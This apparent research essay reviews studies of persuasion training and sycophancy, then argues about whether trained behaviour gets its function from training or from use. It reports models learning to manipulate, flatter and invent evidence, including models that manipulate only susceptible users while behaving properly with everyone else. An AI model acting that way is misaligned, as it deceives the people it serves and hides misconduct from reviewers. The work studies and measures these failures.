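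Researchers compared two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. In the first, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

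Training models to imitate successful conversations barely changed their persuasiveness (+0.26 percentage points, which could be chance) and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. Choosing the best reply made the models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The second method leaves the model that writes the replies unchanged. It resembles running an A/B test at every turn of the conversation, with predicted reactions instead of real ones. Gradient descent had trained the reward model, but the loss of accuracy came from choosing among finished texts.

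False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model, when told to use made-up information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more factual claims, true or false, did tend to persuade better, by about 0.3 points per claim. Choosing the best reply added 1.15 claims per conversation, and models that made more claims were often less accurate. But at 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims explain only about a third of a point, so the reward model must have favored other features as well.

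Ordinary commercial training can have similar effects. The researchers compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models personal information about the people they were talking to, but tailoring political arguments to each person made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive.

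### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme manipulation and deception to get it. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

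In this early demonstration, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find an average of two with susceptible users, and none about 13% of the time.

OpenAI had a problem with users' approval in a real product when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

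*OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary of the company's account, attributes the model's flattery to several training changes that together weakened the main reward signal. One change added a reward signal based on user feedback, which probably made the flattery worse. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

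OpenAI had run A/B tests before the launch, and users rated the new version favorably. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company went ahead because of the users' ratings. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not mention sycophancy.

Unlike Upworthy's test, which compared two texts, this A/B test helped OpenAI choose between models that gradient descent had already shaped, so choosing a model meant accepting all its habits. The test was also poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. If people enjoy hearing that they are right, both their feedback during training and their ratings in the test will favor an agreeable model.

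Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there wanted the model to fuel people's anger. The company probably didn't foresee the flattery at launch, although its testers' unease gave it a reason to look more closely. StubHub kept showing fees late in the purchase after seeing the effect, whereas OpenAI withdrew the update once users complained. OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behavior block future launches.

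### An advertising model trained on clicks

Meta trained its advertising model, AdLlama, on real people's clicks, so it would be a good model in which to look for the effects that El and Zou found in simulations. But Jiang and colleagues report no measure of manipulation, so the model's higher click-through rate could have come from either clearer or more misleading advertisements.

Meta could test fairly easily whether rewarding clicks changed how many claims AdLlama adds to advertisements. A reviewer could count the claims that appear in AdLlama's version of an advertisement but not in the advertiser's original, then do the same for the imitation-only model that Meta compared it with.

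Developers have been more cautious about politics than about advertising. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Whether manipulative cues persuade

A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that manipulation works and that any reward for persuasion will therefore select it. Its 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided arguments.

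The researchers didn't train the model to persuade. In some conversations, they told it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others, they gave it a position to argue for, didn't mention the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy discussions, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one cue when they had told it to use them, and 8.8% did when they hadn't.

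When the model was instructed to manipulate, more than three times as many of its responses contained cues, but this made little difference to people's opinions on policy. Among participants who started out on the other side, about 49% changed sides when the model had these instructions and 46% when it didn't, a gap that chance could easily explain. Both versions of the model did better than the cards, which changed the minds of 31%.

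People were more likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where the model maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information, and less likely to where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations rather than experimental results, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

Instructions to manipulate did make a difference on other subjects. For example, they led more people to switch their preferred supplement. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy discussions, so they couldn't tell whether the cues caused the difference.

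Training on a reward for persuasion should strengthen only the manipulative tactics that work on whoever supplies the reward. If appeals to guilt do put people off, for example, a reward for changing people's opinions would make those appeals rarer. In most of these experiments, another language model supplied the reward.

### What simulated audiences and model judges can show

Simulated audiences are good for comparing rewards. Wei and colleagues could run the same trials before the same juror with and without a penalty, so the difference in conduct came from the training. They could also let a model lie thousands of times without harming anyone. Their results show that rewarding a model for changing an audience's beliefs can select for invented evidence when the audience can't check it.

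These experiments don't show how often this would happen with human customers, who can return a product or warn their friends. A model may also learn to please its simulated audience in ways that wouldn't sway people. El and Zou acknowledge that their simulated characters may have preferred texts written in the characters' own style. The human buyers' choices suggest that this preference doesn't fully explain the sales results, but El and Zou didn't run a similar check with human voters or social media users.

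Simulated users can also change how a model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the share of responses with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% where the tested model had been told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% where it had not. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from the real ones.

Simulations may also exaggerate how well manipulation works. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 existing models advised a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, in 1,000 situations. Another copy of GPT-4o scored how manipulative each conversation was and how well the user resisted. The two scores had a correlation of −0.89, so users resisted much less in more manipulative conversations. Emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly linked to lower resistance, whereas appeals to guilt were linked to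 less persuasion among DeepMind's human participants.

Part of that difference probably comes from the method. Yue and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages of 200 conversations each, which removes most of the variation between individual conversations. The same judge gave both scores, so it may also have taken manipulation by the adviser as a sign that the user was giving in.

Model judges are most reliable when they have something definite to check, such as whether a fact appears in a list of evidence, and manipulative tone is harder to judge. DeepMind's judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Experts' labels matched the judge's only slightly better than chance, and matched lay reviewers' labels even less well.

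Even a small error rate matters when misconduct is rare. El and Zou checked their sales judge on twenty pitches, ten of which were honest, and it made no false accusations. A judge that wrongly accused 1% of honest pitches would pass that check nine times out of ten. But even if all of Qwen's pitches before training had been honest, such a judge would have accused about as many of them as El and Zou's judge did.

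## Whether trained behaviour has its function from training or from use

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the judgements of raters, people it pays to compare answers. A rater describes her plan to open a café and gets two replies. One calls the plan brilliant, and the other points out that the rent would use up all the café's income. She prefers the first. Many other raters make similar choices, so training makes such praise more common. The company then offers the chatbot to the public as a business adviser, and the chatbot tells a customer that a hopeless plan is brilliant. One could say that the chatbot is doing what training shaped it to do, or that it is failing at its job.

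Philosophers have mostly argued about this while asking what, if anything, the states inside a language model represent. On an influential view, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, so answering that question requires knowing where a trained network's functions come from.

### Functions from training

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives learning the role that natural selection plays in other theories. Suppose a rat in a maze goes a certain way and finds food. The food reinforces the behaviour and the internal processing that produced it, so the rat tends to go the same way next time. Shea calls this stabilization. Getting food is then a function of the behaviour, even though the rat has had no offspring. Shea also requires the animal to reach the result fairly reliably, from various starting points and in various conditions.

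Shea's account suits language models better than some of its rivals. Stabilization, as Shea describes it, requires only feedback that keeps or strengthens a behaviour because of its results. Millikan's direct functions require copying and Garson's require a population, and it is doubtful whether a single model in training has either.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this idea to chatbots. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from its ultimate functions, what it is supposed to achieve by doing so. Developers tell raters to rank answers by norms such as honesty, then train the chatbot with a reward model based on the rankings. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the chatbot acquires the function of making true statements, so a false statement is a failure even if the chatbot makes many of them. They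 compare these failures to the false alarms of prey animals, which often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

Butlin had already made a similar distinction in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He argued that language models can't understand human language because they perform only linguistic tasks, but he was more hopeful about chatbots, whose tasks can concern the world outside the text.

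In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that further training selects for internal states that help a model give true answers. These states persist because they carry information that matters for success.

The same argument applies to flattery. The developer may have told raters to reward honesty, but training depends on which answers they actually preferred. If they preferred praise, an internal state that tracked what a person wanted to hear would also have persisted because it helped the model succeed. Flattery would then have the function of pleasing raters, for the same reason that accurate answers have the function of being accurate. A model can have both functions, and they conflict when someone proposes a café that is bound to fail. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that feedback from human preferences will make answers fit the conversation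 better before it makes them more responsive to the facts. If so, training may stabilize pleasing answers more easily than true ones.

The reward model complicates this slightly, because a program cannot be pleased. If it scores flattery highly because the raters liked flattery, pleasing people is still part of the explanation. But a reward model can also favour features that no rater cared about. If it favoured answers with many exclamation marks, for example, these would have the function of raising the score but not of pleasing anyone.

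### Functions from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects this whole approach for AI systems. Because they are artifacts, the paper derives their functions from what people want them for. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only text prediction.

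It is harder to derive the functions of a network's parts from its engineers' intentions. A watchmaker knows what each wheel is for, but training produces the parts of a neural network, and engineers mostly don't know what they do. Hurshman (2024) argued that these parts have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

The conference paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it survive by forming the plates. According to the paper, forming plates is therefore a function of the minerals. In general, a part has the function F if doing F contributes to the whole system's deployment function.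 The engineers must have a purpose for the system, but they don't need any beliefs about the part.

This is a good answer to Hurshman, but the example doesn't show that history is irrelevant. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe partly because their harbours lasted, and if so, the minerals have the same function on an etiological account. The two accounts differ over the first batch. On the deployment account, the minerals had their function as soon as somebody used the concrete for a harbour, whereas on the etiological account they had it only once the concrete's durability had helped to keep the recipe in use.

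The paper proposes three requirements for a theory of functions in this area and argues that deployment functions meet all three. The theory should allow parts to malfunction, which is difficult on Cummins's account of functions as mere contributions to a system. It should allow internal states to misrepresent. It should also fit the explanations that researchers want when they study a network's internal workings. Etiological functions meet the first two requirements, but the paper argues that they fail the third, because these researchers usually want to know how a part contributes to a model's current tasks, whatever its role in training.

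That is persuasive for someone repairing a network, but less so for someone who wants to know why a model flatters people or whether it will do so in a new setting. After Wei and colleagues rewarded a model for persuading jurors, it invented more facts when it tried to interest a buyer in a house. Its training history was a better guide to this behaviour than the purpose of the new task, which gave it no reason to lie.

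### A failing adviser

The chatbot that praises a hopeless café plan is performing one of its functions on the training account, but failing on the deployment account, because the company deployed it to give useful advice. Even then, the part of the network that produces the praise isn't broken, because it has no function in an adviser if it contributes nothing to the advice. This fits the claim in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) that an artifact can "malfunction relative to intention while still operating according to its actual structure".

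The deployment account is not always reassuring for the company. Suppose the company deploys the same chatbot to keep people talking, and its praise does so. Praise then has that function, just as the Roman minerals had theirs, even if nobody at the company knows the chatbot flatters anyone. So a manipulative tactic that no one planned can get a function from use as well as from training, provided somebody has a goal it serves.

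A company may also have several goals at once. It may advertise a product as an adviser but judge it by how long people use it, and some users may only want cheering up. The definition of deployment functions includes designers, deployers and users without ranking them, so the praise can serve one purpose and defeat another. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that theories of ordinary artifacts already disagree on this point, with some deriving functions from designers' intentions and others from users' practices and goals.

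Dong and Piccinini argue in *Rethinking Functions* that a feature of an artifact has the function of doing whatever it regularly contributes to its users' goals, whether somebody designed it, copied it or produced it by accident. Flattery would then have no function for a customer who wants to know whether her café can survive, however much it earns the company. This account preserves the customer's point of view, but it leaves out what best explains why the flattery is there.

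The company is like the health reporter who ends a headline with "Here's why" to inform patients, although the form may have the direct function of getting clicks. A supporter of Millikan could likewise say that the chatbot has the derived function of helping customers, because its developers intended that, and that its flattery has the function of pleasing people, because of the training. Shea also accepts that intentional design can confer a function without stabilization. Both theories therefore take intentions into account, and the remaining dispute is whether training can add a function that nobody wanted.

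I think there is a stronger case for attributing a behaviour's function to training when we want to explain the behaviour, and to deployment when we want to judge a product.

The reporter has an excuse that the company may lack, because other publishers gave "Here's why" its function. A company that trained its own chatbot also chose the raters and their instructions. The reporter can delete the phrase from her headline, but the company can't remove flattery from its chatbot that way.

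Training and use can also overlap. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model can learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters, and they think this can give it a function that lasts only as long as the conversation. A shop that pastes ten successful sales pitches into a chatbot's instructions might give the chatbot the function of producing similar pitches during each conversation.

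### Flattery that nobody rewarded

All of this assumes that training rewarded the flattery. But a model picks up manipulative tactics from human text in pretraining, and a particular flattering answer may be left over from that stage. If so, it doesn't have the function of pleasing raters, and Butlin's point about purely linguistic tasks suggests that its only function is to continue a text plausibly.

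A leftover behaviour may still have a function from its earlier history. Dong and Piccinini discuss bacteria that pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from other bacteria, and argue that the gene has a function in its new host immediately, without selection there. In a comment on their post, the philosopher Fabian Hundertmark asks whether such a gene might already have its own selection history. The phrase "Here's why" could have one too. If a model ends a headline with the phrase only because human headlines did, and would have used a different ending if they had, its headline is a copy in Millikan's sense. The phrase could then keep the direct function of getting clicks, even if no one ever rewarded the model for using it. This is less plausible for flattery in general, which has no fixed wording to copy and is easy for people to reinvent.

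Flattery could also become more common in training without being rewarded itself. Hundertmark mentions genes that spread because they are linked to a useful neighbour. On his view they get no function, because selection doesn't favour them for anything they do. Similarly, raters might reward a warm tone, and if the parameters that produce warmth also produce unearned praise, the praise would increase even if every rater was indifferent to it.

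### How to find out

An experiment can show whether a given model's flattery is a by-product, but it can't settle whether trained behaviour has its function from training or from use, because supporters of both views could accept the same results.

A developer could start by giving the model 1,000 weak business plans before and after reward training and counting how often it praises them. The earlier version should already have learned to answer questions by imitating examples, because a model fresh from pretraining may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. If the share of plans it praises rises from 6% before reward training to 20% after, the extra praise is not simply left over from human text, but it could still be a side effect of the model becoming warmer.

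To check this, the developer has to stop rewarding praise for its effect. It could train a second copy from the same starting point, with the same plans, but have strangers rate the answers instead of the people who wrote the plans, since praise for somebody else's café doesn't flatter a stranger. The table shows some possible results, all for a model that began at 6%.

| Plans praised after authors' ratings | Plans praised after strangers' ratings | Most likely explanation |
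|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | Praise increased because it pleased the people it flattered |
| 20% | 20% | Both groups rewarded something else, such as warmth, or strangers also like praise |
| 6% | 6% | The praise is left over from earlier training |
| 6% | 2% | Pleasing the authors kept the praise from declining |

The last row shows why a count before and after training isn't enough. The authors' approval kept the praise going while other parts of the training were reducing it, so its frequency didn't change and it looks like a leftover. Shea's account would still give it a function, since feedback can stabilize a behaviour without making it more common. If the result is 20% in both groups, the developer could have raters compare equally warm answers with and without unearned praise, to see whether they prefer the praise itself.

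Continuing to train the finished model without the reward would be a poorer test. Gradient descent changes a habit only if the habit, or something that shares its parameters, affects the score. Flattery that no longer affected the score might therefore persist for a long time, even if it had once been rewarded. The developer should also repeat each kind of training several times, because even a thousand answers from one model reveal little about how much the result varies between runs.

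Some existing experiments come close to this test. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate only the users on whom it worked. Manipulation left over from human text would probably not have been so selective, so theirs very likely had the function of winning approval. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor invented far more evidence after training than before, so most of its inventions weren't leftovers either. When they later penalised misconduct, they still rewarded the effect of lying on the juror, so the result is better evidence of how to suppress the behaviour than of where it came from.

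The flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn update is harder to classify, because the reward based on user feedback was only one of several changes. To learn how much of the flattery came from users' approval, the company would have to retrain the model with the other changes but without that reward.
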